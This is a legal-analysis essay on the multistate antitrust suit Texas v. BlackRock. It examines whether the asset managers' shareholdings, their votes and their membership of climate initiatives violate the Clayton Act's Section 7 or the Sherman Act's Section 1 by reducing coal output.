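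If Texas withdrew, the other twelve states could continue without it. Each sued in its own right and on behalf of its own residents, and the signature pages of the *Stipulated Order of Dismissal of Vanguard with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026) show that each has its own lawyers. The private law firm Cooper & Kirk represents Montana as well as Texas, so it could stay on the case. The federal claims and the remaining claims under the other states' laws would survive. Because BlackRock and State Street have filed their answers, Texas could no longer withdraw simply by giving notice and would need either the signatures of all the parties or the judge's permission.

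If Texas left the case, the other states would lose the office that has led it, the claims under Texas law, and the claims on behalf of the coalition's largest population. The managers might also ask to move the case to a court outside Texas. The remaining states would have to decide whether to keep paying for a complicated trial over coal output, possibly for much smaller damages. Missouri, at least, said after the Vanguard settlement that it would keep supporting efforts to hold asset managers accountable.

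## When holding or voting shares in rivals can break the law

BlackRock and State Street could lose under Section 7 of the Clayton Act even if the states never prove that the managers agreed on anything. In his August 2025 order, Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas assumed that the states' allegations were true. On that basis, he concluded that the managers had acquired shares, that the shares gave them enough influence, that their conduct was likely to reduce competition, and that it had already done harm. He also decided that the investment exemption did not protect them.

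### The acquisition

Index funds buy shares whenever savers put money in, so no single purchase stands out as the cause of a fall in coal output. The managers argued that the states had to identify a purchase that caused the fall. Kernodle disagreed, relying mainly on the Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *United States v. du Pont*.

The chemical company du Pont bought a 23% stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and supplied the carmaker with paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the suit despite the delay, holding that the government could act at any time when the shareholding threatened competition. It concluded that the stake, as well as the quality of du Pont's products, had helped du Pont become General Motors' leading supplier at the expense of other paint and fabric makers. In 1961 the Court ordered du Pont to sell the shares.

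Du Pont had built up its 23% over several purchases, and the justices considered the whole stake, although the managers described *du Pont* as a case about one transaction. Kernodle also cited *ITT Continental Baking* (1975), about a bakery company that had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) not to buy other bakeries and then bought some anyway. The Supreme Court ruled that the company owed a penalty for each day it kept what it had bought, rather than one penalty per purchase, reasoning partly that "acquisition" in Section 7 includes holding as well as buying.

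This is the firmest part of the order. Under it, a fund that bought its shares lawfully can become liable years later because of what its manager does with them. The Justice Department and the FTC took the same view in their joint statement to the court. They argued that plaintiffs need not link the harm to a specific purchase, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC and DOJ File Joint Statement of Interest*.

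### How much influence is enough

An investor can violate Section 7 without controlling a company. Kernodle cited *Denver & Rio Grande* (1967) for this point. In that case, the bus company Greyhound planned to buy 20% of a parcel business owned by railroads. The Supreme Court held that the federal transport regulator should have considered the effect on competition before approving the share sale, but it did not decide that Greyhound's purchase was illegal.

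Kernodle added the managers' stakes together to show that they had enough influence. In seven of the nine coal companies, the total exceeded du Pont's 23% stake. He also noted that the managers were generally among the largest shareholders, and that the Supreme Court had considered du Pont's stake more powerful because the other shares were widely spread.

Adding the three managers' stakes together is the weakest step in Kernodle's reasoning, and he did not explain why Section 7 allows a court to do it. Du Pont was one company voting one block of shares, and for a time Pierre du Pont chaired both companies. If the three managers' stakes were equal, each would hold only about 8 to 11% of those seven coal companies. Section 7 prohibits acquisitions by a "person", and the states accuse each manager of violating it "alone and in isolation". The Investment Company Institute (2025) objected that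 most academic supporters of the common-ownership theory look at one investor's holdings at a time.

Combining the stakes of investors who act as a group would make sense. In a 2007 case that Kernodle cited, the FTC challenged a plan by two private equity firms to buy 22.6% of a company together when they already owned half of its competitor. But the three managers bought their shares separately, so the states would need to prove that the managers later agreed to use them together. Otherwise, the Section 7 claim has to rest on each manager's own stake.

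Economists count all the common owners because the modified concentration index includes every shareholder's effect on a company's incentives, whether or not the shareholders coordinate. That may be a sensible way to predict prices, but it does not show which investor a court should hold responsible.

Vanguard's settlement makes the problem worse for the states. If Vanguard held a third of the combined stake in each company, BlackRock and State Street together would hold at most 22.8% of any one company. The states can reply that Vanguard's shares still counted when the alleged pressure took place, but this again assumes the three acted together.

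Kernodle found further support in a 1963 case in which the Supreme Court considered 30% clearly threatening. But that figure was the share of the Philadelphia banking market that two merging banks would have held, not the share of a company's stock that gives an investor influence.

The states could still win against a single manager. Neither *du Pont* nor *Denver* set a minimum stake, and the federal agencies argue that a stake is large enough if it lets the investor influence the company in a way that harms competition. BlackRock, a leading shareholder in all nine coal companies, could plausibly get executives' attention, though the re-election of directors it opposed suggests its influence had limits.

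### Conduct and harm

The states base the conduct part of their claim on the managers' climate memberships, public statements, votes and company meetings. Only the votes and meetings clearly involve using shares. The memberships and statements are mainly evidence of the managers' aims. For example, Vanguard announced in March 2022 that it would vote against the responsible committee chair at companies that did not disclose how their strategy allowed for market changes in line with the Paris Agreement, but the managers say it never cast such a vote at a coal company.

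The states allege that Vanguard conveyed to coal executives in meetings that it expected lower output, but the order quotes no such request from those meetings. BlackRock and State Street cited climate disclosures and targets as the reasons for their votes. The claim about those votes therefore depends on the allegation, which Kernodle accepted for now, that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by producing less. Without that allegation, the votes would look much more like ordinary complaints about disclosure.

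Section 7 requires proof only of likely harm, but the states say harm has already happened. The managers respond that coal output rose after 2020. The agencies consider this irrelevant, because companies can increase output and still produce less than they would have without shareholder pressure. Kernodle noted that the managers had not argued that the companies could not return to their 2019 output. The managers could still argue this at trial, where evidence about shortages of workers and rail capacity would matter.

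SIFMA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2025) points out that, in the states' own figures, some of the listed coal companies increased production while some private producers cut theirs. Total output can therefore hide large differences between companies. If the managers' pressure worked, the states should be able to show that it changed decisions at particular mines.

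### The two conditions of the investment exemption

The exemption covers an investor only if it bought its shares solely for investment and does not use them, or try to use them, to reduce competition substantially. Kernodle considered only the second condition, because the conduct the states allege would violate it even if the managers had bought every share solely for investment.

The managers first argued that the exemption gives passive minority investors "bright-line protection". At the June 2025 hearing they accepted that even an institutional investor could lose it by using its shares in certain ways. They still maintained that this required something drastic, such as demanding board seats or threatening to buy enough shares to install new directors. Kernodle rejected that limit because the statute covers use "by voting or otherwise". He also followed the general rule that courts should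 read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

But he accepted that "using" shares means employing them purposely, which matters a great deal for the ownership objection. If an airline's executives avoid fare cuts because they know their largest shareholders also own competitors, those shareholders have not used their shares to bring this about. If they bought solely for investment, the exemption would appear to protect them even if fares rose. The word "using" would also be hard to apply to an analyst who recommends some profitable fare cuts and leaves out others.

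Kernodle made a similar distinction when he answered warnings about the danger to index funds. He wrote that the alleged violation was the acquisition and use of shares to reduce competition, not "mere common ownership." The order therefore gives much more support to claims about pressure on coal companies than to claims about the incentives in the economic model.

The purpose an investor must have is less clear. A manager might want lower emissions and know that a coal company will mine less as a result, but have no wish to raise prices. Kernodle treated an effort to reduce coal output as enough at this stage. A later court might require more evidence that the investor intended to restrict competition, although a good motive would not excuse an intentional restriction.

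The first condition, that shares be held solely for investment, remains unsettled. Elhauge has argued that investors who vote and try to influence executives do not meet it. SIFMA cites decisions that support the opposite view. In *Tracinda* (1979), a federal court in California allowed the investor Kirk Kerkorian, who controlled the film studio MGM, to keep about a quarter of its competitor Columbia Pictures. The court said the decisive factor was whether he had bought the shares to take over Columbia's management. In *Amax* (1975), a Connecticut court refused to block a deal where two companies shared a 20% owner but no directors, officers or employees.

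SIFMA also quotes Senator George Norris, who told the Senate in 1914 that nobody wanted to stop institutions from investing in companies, "whether they are competing or not", as long as the institutions did not use the shares for control. All this is good evidence that an index fund can meet the first condition. It is much weaker evidence that a fund can meet the second, because an investor can use shares to reduce competition without taking over a company.

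The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires investors to notify the government before some large share purchases, has a similar exemption. In 2016 the Justice Department sued the activist fund ValueAct for claiming that exemption when it bought shares in the oilfield companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes, which were planning to merge. The parties settled before the judge gave an opinion, so the settlement reflects the department's interpretation. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Activism and Passivity*, it treated proposals about a company's pricing, production capacity or output as inconsistent with buying solely for investment.

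### Where ordinary governance ends

The agencies tried to reassure investors that most stewardship remains lawful. Dulani and Warr (2025), in *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules*, describe the agencies' joint statement as the first explicit confirmation that talking to companies about governance is consistent with passive investment under antitrust law. The examples include board size and composition, executive pay and better public reporting. The agencies observed that improving governance often helps competition or has no effect on it.

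Kernodle adopted the same distinction. Investors may discuss how a company governs itself and oversees its executives, but the exemption does not protect them if they discourage competition among the companies they own. He wrote that the states' allegations went well beyond "typical asset manager behavior".

Executive pay and better public reporting, both on the agencies' list, are harder to classify than they look. Economists think executive pay is one of the channels through which common owners might soften competition, and better public reporting is close to what BlackRock and State Street say they wanted from coal companies. A company that reports last year's emissions reveals little about its plans, but one that reports its future coal production could help competitors restrict theirs. Kernodle did not say how a general request for a climate plan would be classified.

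The agencies' emphasis has also changed. In a 2017 submission to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, the American government said that enforcement against common ownership should require "compelling evidence" of harm in concentrated industries. It warned that making institutions sell shares could significantly affect capital markets. The 2025 statement concerns the use of shares rather than their mere ownership, so it does not directly reverse that position. But Arnold & Porter's *The FTC and DOJ Weigh In on the Applicability of Antitrust Laws* (2025) notes that the statement cited President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, and the FTC announced it with an attack on "left-wing ideologues". Another administration might not give the states the same support.

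### How new the theory is

Kernodle knew of no court that had decided whether horizontal shareholding can ever violate Section 7. The closest example he mentioned was *Cleveland Trust*, a 1970s case in which the Justice Department sued a bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of a substantial competitor. He cited it to show that the government had brought such a case, not that a court had ruled the holdings illegal. Even so, it counts against the Investment Company Institute's assertion that no American regulator had ever based an enforcement case on common ownership.

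Another precedent involved Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that owned half of each of two competing dairies. In 2005 a federal appeals court allowed the government's challenge to proceed even though the cooperative had given up its voting rights in one of them. The ruling supports Kernodle's view that partial owners can harm competition, but owning half of a dairy gives far more influence than owning a tenth of a coal company.

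Kernodle's ruling addresses only the complaint, and other judges do not have to follow it. He acknowledged that the states might fail to prove their claim and that the managers might show that the exemption covers "one or all of them". If one manager can qualify while another does not, the court will have to examine what each did.

### The industry's reply

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the managers called their activities "commonplace" for the index funds that millions of Americans use to save for retirement. SIFMA's legal argument is that shareholders have a right to vote, and that a vote cannot "bring about" a loss of competition if it neither binds a company's executives nor gives the investor control. If voting disqualified investors from the exemption, SIFMA argues, they could keep it only by never voting or talking to companies.

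The argument is persuasive against a rule that penalises all voting, but Kernodle did not adopt such a rule. An investor can vote on directors at every coal company and keep the exemption if it is not trying to reduce competition. SIFMA also gives too little weight to the word "attempting". Losing a vote may show that an investor had little influence, but the investor could still have been trying to use it.

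The Investment Company Institute argues that the funds, not the managers, own the shares, and that each manager owes duties to clients with different aims. This is a strong objection to the economic model but a weaker defence to a claim about voting, because the managers decide how to vote the shares. Section 7 also covers indirect acquisitions.

Both groups warn that a broad ruling would make saving more expensive. SIFMA asks how a fund could know which companies compete, how it should treat companies with many products, and who would decide which markets were too concentrated. An index fund holds thousands of companies whose products change constantly, so these are serious practical problems for any limit on ownership. They matter less if liability depends on conduct, since a manager can usually tell when it is asking competing companies to produce less. Kernodle thought the warnings were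 overstated and said an industry wanting special treatment should ask Congress for it.

### The case for a broader rule

Some scholars would apply Section 7 to common ownership without evidence of pressure. In *Horizontal Shareholding*, Elhauge proposed that the agencies investigate markets where the modified concentration index (MHHI) exceeds 2,500 and common ownership accounts for more than 200 points of it (the MHHI delta). The average airline route in 2014 had an MHHI delta of about 2,500 and would easily have qualified.

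Scott Morton and Hovenkamp (2018) argue that existing merger enforcement tools are enough to challenge large shareholdings in competing companies if the evidence shows that they threaten to reduce output and raise prices. In their view, a plaintiff does not have to prove exactly how the shareholdings raise prices. Courts already block mergers based on their likely effects, without waiting for a company to announce a price increase.

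Common ownership is only partly comparable to a merger because it leaves the companies under separate managements, and the link between shareholdings and prices needs more explanation. Scott Morton and Hovenkamp also make their conclusion conditional on evidence that economists still dispute. Kernodle cited their work and Elhauge's to show that the theory was serious, but he did not need to reach a conclusion as strong as either of theirs.

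### Proposals to limit common ownership

In 2017 Scott Morton joined the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl in proposing a simpler rule. In concentrated industries, an institution could own as much as it liked of a single company, but no more than 1% of the industry if it held shares in more than one competitor. Index funds could exceed the limit if they became entirely passive, which meant not talking to executives and casting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders.

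In *Antitrust for Institutional Investors* (2018), law professor Edward Rock and economist Daniel Rubinfeld proposed a safe harbour from Section 7 of the Clayton Act. It would cover investors that held less than 15% of a company, had no representatives on its board and engaged only in normal governance activity. These investors could hold shares in every competitor in an industry without first working out how concentrated the industry was.

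Suppose a manager holds 10% of every company in a concentrated industry. The proposals would leave it with these choices:

| Choice | Shares it could keep | Influence it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and co-authors: small stakes | 1% of each company | Votes and meetings, with a tenth of the votes |
| Posner and co-authors: one company | Any stake in one company | Votes and meetings at that company only |
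| Posner and co-authors: passive index fund | 10% of each company | None |
| Rock and Rubinfeld: safe harbour | 10% of each company | Ordinary votes and governance discussions |

The first proposal would protect savers more if common ownership does raise prices, because it would change incentives as well as conduct. It would also be much more disruptive, because a fund limited to one company per industry could not track the S&P 500. Posner and his co-authors argued that savers would still keep most of the benefits of diversification.

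SIFMA also uses Rock and Rubinfeld's work to warn about asset managers not voting. If managers that together own 30% of a company stop voting, a hedge fund with 10% of the shares would have about 14% of the potential vote. Proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, could also gain influence. Voting in the same proportions as other shareholders has the same effect, because it leaves the decision entirely to them. Whether this helps competition depends on who those other shareholders are.

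Rock and Rubinfeld's rule would be much easier for index funds to comply with. But three managers with 10% each would all qualify for its protection, even though their combined 30% would exceed du Pont's 23%. The rule would also protect the holdings that Elhauge considers dangerous, as long as investors used them only for ordinary governance.

Either proposal would weaken a universal owner that wanted to reduce harm across an industry. A manager with 1% of each company would have far fewer votes, and a fully passive fund could not ask for anything. An investor limited to one company could press that company hard, but competitors could take any sales the company lost as a result.

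The earlier example of two polluting companies shows how much this could matter. An investor with equal stakes in both companies gains from cleaner equipment if its other holdings would have borne more than about 15% of the avoided harm. If it has the same percentage stake in only one company, and only that company installs the equipment, the threshold rises to about 31%, because the company loses more profit by acting alone and prevents less than half as much harm.

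Under Rock and Rubinfeld's proposal, the universal owner could keep its shares in both companies, but it would probably lose the safe harbour if it asked them to change how they produce. Even then, the request would not automatically be illegal. A court would have to decide whether the owner was using its shares to reduce competition or only to reduce pollution, which is essentially the question that *Texas v. BlackRock* leaves open. Vanguard's settlement is stricter because it bars Vanguard from urging a company to take any particular step to cut carbon emissions, even one that would leave the company's output unchanged.

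## When joining the same investor initiative counts as an agreement

The Section 7 claim could succeed against a manager that never spoke to the others, but Section 1 requires an agreement. According to ESG Today's *Texas Launches Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*, the states allege that the managers "effectively formed a syndicate" when they joined NZAM and, in two cases, Climate Action 100+. Hundreds of other investors joined these groups, and at the June 2025 hearing the states accepted that not every member had been part of the alleged conspiracy. They therefore have to prove that the three managers had an understanding beyond membership.

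### Agreement or coincidence

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to do so. Two petrol stations on the same road may charge the same price because each owner can read the other's sign. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and Section 1 does not prohibit it, even if both owners realise that matching each other keeps prices high.

A plaintiff can prove an agreement directly, such as with a recording of competitors fixing a price or an employee's admission that they did. Few conspirators leave such evidence, so most plaintiffs rely on similar conduct together with "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement a more likely explanation than independent choice. Courts have looked for a shared motive, opportunities to conspire, false explanations, exchanges of price information, and conduct that would have hurt each company unless the others did the same. The law firm Faegre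 Drinker notes that federal courts have struggled to define how much proof is enough.

In *Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto stopped supplying a discount distributor after other distributors complained about its prices. The Supreme Court held that the complaints and the cut-off did not by themselves prove an agreement, because a manufacturer may listen to its distributors and then decide for itself. The plaintiff needed evidence that tended to exclude independent action. The discount distributor still won because it had evidence that Monsanto had pressed other distributors to keep their prices up.

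The leading case on what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a lawsuit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone subscribers sued the four companies that dominated local service after the breakup of AT&T. Each company had obstructed new competitors in its own region, and none had made a serious attempt to enter another's. One company's chief executive had said that entering a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court held that the subscribers had to allege facts that suggested a conspiracy, and that behaviour merely compatible with one was not enough.

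The plaintiff must show more as a case goes on. A complaint needs only enough facts to reasonably expect that discovery will produce evidence of an agreement, and it may proceed even if the judge thinks proof is improbable. After discovery, the plaintiff must have evidence that tends to rule out independent action, or the judge can end the case without a trial. The managers lost at the complaint stage.

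### What the managers did alike

The states presented the managers' membership of the initiatives as direct evidence of an agreement. Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas disagreed, because an investor that joins makes a commitment to the public, not necessarily to the other members. However, he also wrote that joining initiatives whose goals naturally led to lower coal output was "strong evidence" of a common scheme. Joining an initiative therefore does not prove a conspiracy, but it can make one much more plausible.

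He then considered what else the managers had done.

| Conduct | Similarities | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Joining NZAM | All three joined in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day | State Street joined a few weeks later; Vanguard left in 2022 |
| Joining Climate Action 100+ | BlackRock and State Street both joined in 2020 | They joined ten months apart; Vanguard never joined |
| Public statements | All three encouraged companies to address climate change | BlackRock asked for emissions targets, State Street scored companies, and Vanguard asked how they set their targets |
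| Votes at coal companies | BlackRock and State Street opposed directors over climate disclosure | They did not always oppose the same directors; the states cite no such vote by Vanguard |
| Meetings with coal companies | Vanguard met at least four of them | The states allege routine meetings only by Vanguard |

The managers argued that these differences showed they had not acted in parallel. Kernodle replied that conspirators do not have to act identically or at the same moment, and that anyone who knowingly joins a conspiracy is as liable as its leaders. Both points are correct, but the second applies only once a plaintiff has shown that an investor joined. Until then, an investor's small role can be a reason to doubt that it joined at all. Vanguard had the strongest basis for that argument, but it has now settled.

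### The three plus factors

Kernodle called the question of agreement "a close call". What tipped it in the states' favour was three plus factors.

The first was a moral motive. He inferred from the managers' memberships that they felt obliged to fight climate change, and State Street had publicly said it joined Climate Action 100+ because of the growing threat of climate change. But someone who sincerely believes companies should cut emissions has a reason to press them whether or not anyone else does. In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited commentators who distinguish suspicious behaviour from "independent responses to common stimuli". Public concern about climate change in 2020 and 2021 was a very strong common stimulus.

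He also found an economic motive. The managers had billions of dollars invested in coal companies that allegedly made large profits when prices soared in 2022, and pressure from all three was more likely to work than pressure from one. But joint pressure is more likely to work for anything shareholders might want, including removing an incompetent chief executive. The subscribers in *Twombly* had also alleged a compelling shared motive, and their complaint failed.

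The remaining plus factor was the managers' alleged agreement to press coal companies to disclose their future output. Kernodle cited a 1990 appeals court decision for the point that an agreement to exchange production figures can be evidence of an agreement to restrict supply. This reasoning is partly circular because the states also have to prove the agreement on disclosure, which Kernodle inferred largely from the same conduct and motives he used to infer the agreement on output.

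The most persuasive evidence of an agreement is often conduct that would have made no sense for one manager acting alone, and none of the three factors is conduct of that kind. A manager can vote against a director at almost no cost and without knowing how anyone else will vote. The states' case would be much stronger if discovery showed that a manager had departed from its own voting policy to match another's, or had waited for another's promise before acting.

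Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit* reports that a federal judge threw out Michigan's suit alleging that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay the shift to renewable energy, ruling that the allegations did not amount to valid antitrust claims.

### The managers' other explanations

At the dismissal hearing, the managers' lawyers argued that the firms had not tried to influence coal companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, Vanguard Fight High-Stakes Texas Collusion Case* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with votes against directors that BlackRock and State Street themselves attributed to poor climate disclosure. The managers' argument that each firm made its own decisions is more convincing.

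The managers point out that they owe duties to their clients and that they publicly reserved the right to act independently. Kernodle treated this as a factual dispute to resolve later. Such a disclaimer would be worthless if private emails showed the firms planning their votes together, but without such emails it is some evidence against an agreement, because the other members were on notice not to rely on the firm's support.

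Voting records should be more informative. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists aligned votes on disclosure among the allegations that persuaded the court. BlackRock and State Street both judged companies against the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, so they would sometimes have opposed the same director even if they had never spoken. A good test would compare their votes with those of investors that used the same framework but joined neither initiative. If those investors voted much the same way, membership probably made little difference.

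Membership was too common to distinguish the three firms from other asset managers. In *Guilt by (Climate) Association* (2026), Hanawalt and Fitch, two lawyers at Columbia University's climate law centre, write that most of the world's largest asset managers belonged to the alliances. Many clients wanted climate commitments, so a firm that refused to join risked losing business to one that had joined. The three firms' shared joining date looks more suspicious, but it would be weak evidence of an agreement if NZAM announced new members in batches.

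Hanawalt and Fitch also dispute the states' account of what members had promised, arguing that the states systematically misrepresented the initiatives' documents. NZAM gave its members five options, only one of which was to end support for coal companies that were expanding. Others included phasing out thermal coal investments with no fixed deadline and restricting finance for coal power without carbon capture. The states also claim that Climate Action 100+ used measures that "require" lower coal production, but those measures were two of eighteen factors in a score for a company's net zero strategy. If Hanawalt and Fitch are right, the documents show that members wanted less coal but not that they had promised each other any particular cut.

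The managers can also argue that they had little financial reason to want their own companies to sell less. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of agreeing to sell at a loss for some twenty years. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff with an economically implausible theory needs stronger evidence than usual. The coal theory is plausible in this respect, because a cut across the whole industry can raise profits. But asset managers earn such small fees that their share of the gain would be a poor reason to risk triple damages, which makes the moral motive much easier to believe than the economic one.

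### Quality marks and climate pledges

The managers compared the initiatives to trade associations, which bring competitors together for lawful purposes. They relied on the Fifth Circuit's *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), which binds federal judges in Texas.

Consolidated made sucker rods, the steel rods that work the pump at the bottom of an oil well. It had found a cheaper way to make them in three pieces, and in June 1981 it applied to put the institute's quality logo on them. The institute didn't agree until April 1983. Consolidated sued, arguing that a trade association is a "walking conspiracy" of its members.

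The judges rejected that description and ruled for the institute. Consolidated had sold nearly 12 million feet of its rods without the logo in 1981, and nobody had stopped customers from buying them. The committee that doubted the design was made up of companies that bought rods and had no reason to drive a supplier out of business. The judges contrasted this with a Chicago case in which the sole gas supplier had agreed to serve only homes with appliances approved by an industry association, so customers could not use an unapproved one even if they preferred it.

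Kernodle distinguished the climate initiatives from the institute because the initiatives asked their members for commitments and their goals threatened the whole coal industry. The institute had only declined to recommend certain products.

The difference in goals is more convincing. A quality standard may keep out a bad rod, but it does not limit how many good rods companies sell, while an initiative that expects coal production to fall towards zero concerns the quantity produced. The difference over commitments is less clear. Only the initiatives' members made promises, and the coal companies remained free to mine as much as they liked. Whether they were free in practice depended on how much they feared the managers' votes, and shareholders re-elected the directors whom BlackRock and State Street opposed.

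Kernodle added that he was not suggesting the initiatives themselves were where an illegal agreement was made. This fits the usual rule, which JD Supra's *Conspiracies and Trade Associations* explains: membership alone may not make someone part of a conspiracy, but members who use an association to adopt and enforce anticompetitive rules can be liable. The Fifth Circuit also requires proof that there was a single plan and that those who carried it out knew its general scope. An investor that joined for the publicity and never changed a vote should therefore be fairly safe under Section 1.

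### Agreements organised through a central party

Conspirators do not need to meet or speak to each other. The classic example is *Interstate Circuit* (1939), which Kernodle cited for the point that a conspiracy can form without simultaneous action. A Texas cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for films that had already played at his, and from showing those films as double features. The distributors largely complied, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with each other.

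The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal. A distributor that imposed the terms alone would probably have lost business to the rest, so accepting made sense only if the others accepted too. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The cinema manager was the hub, the distributors were the spokes, and the understanding among them was the rim.

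A hub-and-spoke theory would treat a climate initiative as the hub and the asset managers as the spokes. As in *Interstate Circuit*, each manager could see who else had joined and what they had committed to do. But a manager that opposed a coal company's director by itself would not have lost much to its competitors, so its decision did not depend on theirs. The inference of agreement was so strong in *Interstate Circuit* because each film distributor's decision did depend on the others', and that fact is largely missing here.

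One can also treat the asset managers as the hub and the coal companies as the spokes. This comparison is closer because a coal company that cuts output alone loses sales to the others, but each can earn more if they all cut together, as in the earlier two-company example. Each coal company could also learn from public letters what investors wanted from the rest. S&P Global quotes the states' allegation that the managers gave coal companies incentives to "operate as a cartel".

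But the states have not sued the coal companies, and Kernodle described the alleged agreement as one among investors. A coal company could also have mined less because it expected power stations to close or wanted to please a large shareholder. If the states could prove a rim, the legal position would change a great deal, because the coal companies would have agreed as competitors to restrict output. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied the per se rule to Apple for organising an agreement among book publishers to raise e-book prices, even though Apple was not a publisher.

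### How investors can restrain the sale of coal

Section 1 is not limited to agreements among the companies that sell the product. Kernodle accepted that the structure of the alleged agreement was new, but he found its purpose and effect familiar, calling it a "concerted attempt to reduce output", a phrase from the sucker rod case. Under the rule of reason, the states have to show that the agreement harmed competition. For now, it was enough that prices had risen while the companies' output had fallen. The managers argued that a declining industry would not have returned to its 2019 output anyway, but Kernodle replied that this was possible, not certain.

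At trial, the states will need to show that the agreement was powerful enough to affect prices. Hanawalt and Fitch point out how much this depends on the choice of market.

| As alleged by the states | Thermal coal | South Powder River Basin coal |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 522 | 2,409 |
| Share of the nine coal companies | 46% | 63% |

American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The Powder River Basin coal market is well above that threshold, and the broader thermal coal market is far below it. Because other companies produce more than half of thermal coal, a cut in output by the nine companies would encourage those competitors to expand. Hanawalt and Fitch think the states will have to rely on the broader market, because the initiatives' documents never mention the Powder River Basin and only three of the nine companies mine there.

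That seems too strict, because an agreement about thermal coal in general can still raise prices in one region, particularly one that few companies supply. If the listed companies mined 63% of the basin's coal in 2019, their 18.2% cut lowered its total output by about 11%, and the private producers' 6.1% increase raised it by only about 2%. A shortage of trains and workers could also explain why the private producers did not make up the difference.

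Hanawalt and Fitch's main objection is that a cut in emissions is not a cut in output. They cite *California Dental Association* (1999), in which the Supreme Court considered limits on dentists' advertising and said that the relevant output was presumably dental services, not advertising. By analogy, they argue, the relevant output for antitrust law is the supply of coal, not greenhouse gases. They add that a company could in principle reach net zero by buying offsets, or that power stations could capture the carbon. They also say that the states cite no authority for their claim that coal companies can cut emissions only by mining less.

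The distinction is legally correct and would protect many climate campaigns in other industries, but it is less helpful for coal. Burning a ton of Powder River Basin coal releases roughly 1.7 tons of carbon dioxide. Even at $10 a ton, offsets would cost about $17, more than the coal has usually sold for. Carbon capture is also up to power stations, and few have installed it. The states still have to prove their claim, but they have a reasonable chance of doing so.

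The two lawyers also worry that the court will judge what is really a conspiracy claim by the lower standard of Section 7, which requires only likely harm. They argue that the states should have to prove actual effects under both statutes, at least when an investor claims the investment exemption. The exemption's wording weakens their argument, because an investor also loses the exemption by "attempting" to lessen competition.

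### Publishing production plans

The states' other Section 1 claim is that the managers agreed to make coal companies reveal their plans. Under this theory, the exchange of information is itself the violation, so the states could win without proving an agreement to cut output. Courts apply the rule of reason and pay most attention to the kind of information involved. Current and future figures are the most dangerous because competitors can use them to coordinate their next moves. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which hardwood producers exchanged detailed reports on their sales and production, and warned that it could lead to unspoken "harmony" on prices.

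Kernodle accepted that climate disclosures could reveal similar information. Climate Action 100+ wanted mining companies to report "Scope 3, category 11" emissions, which for a coal company are the emissions from burning the coal it sells. A competitor can use these to calculate how much coal the company plans to sell. If a company planned for its coal to emit 170 million tons of carbon dioxide in a year, and each ton of coal emits 1.7 tons, it planned to sell about 100 million tons.

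The calculation gives competitors an advantage only if the figures are about the future. Emissions from last year's coal reveal last year's sales, and the American government already publishes the output of each mine. Listed coal companies also routinely give investors a sales forecast for the coming year. Answers to Vanguard's questions about the relevance of coal decades from now would be too vague to help anyone plan next year's output. Climate Action 100+ comes closest to an exchange of plans when it asks companies to publish the coal production built into their short- and medium-term targets. But as Hanawalt and Fitch point out, even a company's total for thermal coal may not reveal how much it will mine in a particular region.

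Public disclosure also differs from a secret exchange between competitors because customers and investors can see it. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court treated public availability as favouring an exchange. A power company that knows its supplier plans to mine less can look for another supplier in time. The managers have a fairly good answer to this claim, provided buyers learned as much from the disclosures as competitors did.

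### Why a good cause is no defence

The managers cannot defend an agreement to reduce coal output by proving that burning coal damages the climate. Kernodle cited *Alston* (2021), in which the body that runs American college sport defended its limits on benefits for student athletes partly by citing its educational mission. The Supreme Court said that social justifications do not make a restraint of trade less unlawful. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks argued that their merger would help the city attract business, but the Court refused to weigh such social or economic benefits against a loss of competition.

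*Professional Engineers* (1978) is closer to a dispute about safety. A society of engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court did not allow the argument, even though bad engineering can kill people. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry that thought competition too dangerous had to ask Congress for an exception.

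The rule can forbid a cut in output that would leave society better off, as in the earlier example of a very polluting product. The justification is that judges are badly placed to weigh climate damage against electricity bills, and that private companies should not settle such questions among themselves. Hanawalt and Fitch are otherwise critical of the lawsuit, but they accept the second point, that competition principles weigh against letting a handful of firms steer American energy policy, whether their goals are altruistic or selfish.

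Motive can still matter as evidence. Since 1918 the Supreme Court has said that a good intention will not save a harmful restraint but may help a court understand what the parties did and predict the effects. Sincere concern about the climate could help the managers show that each acted for its own reasons. So far it has only hurt them, because Kernodle treated it as a reason to suspect an agreement.

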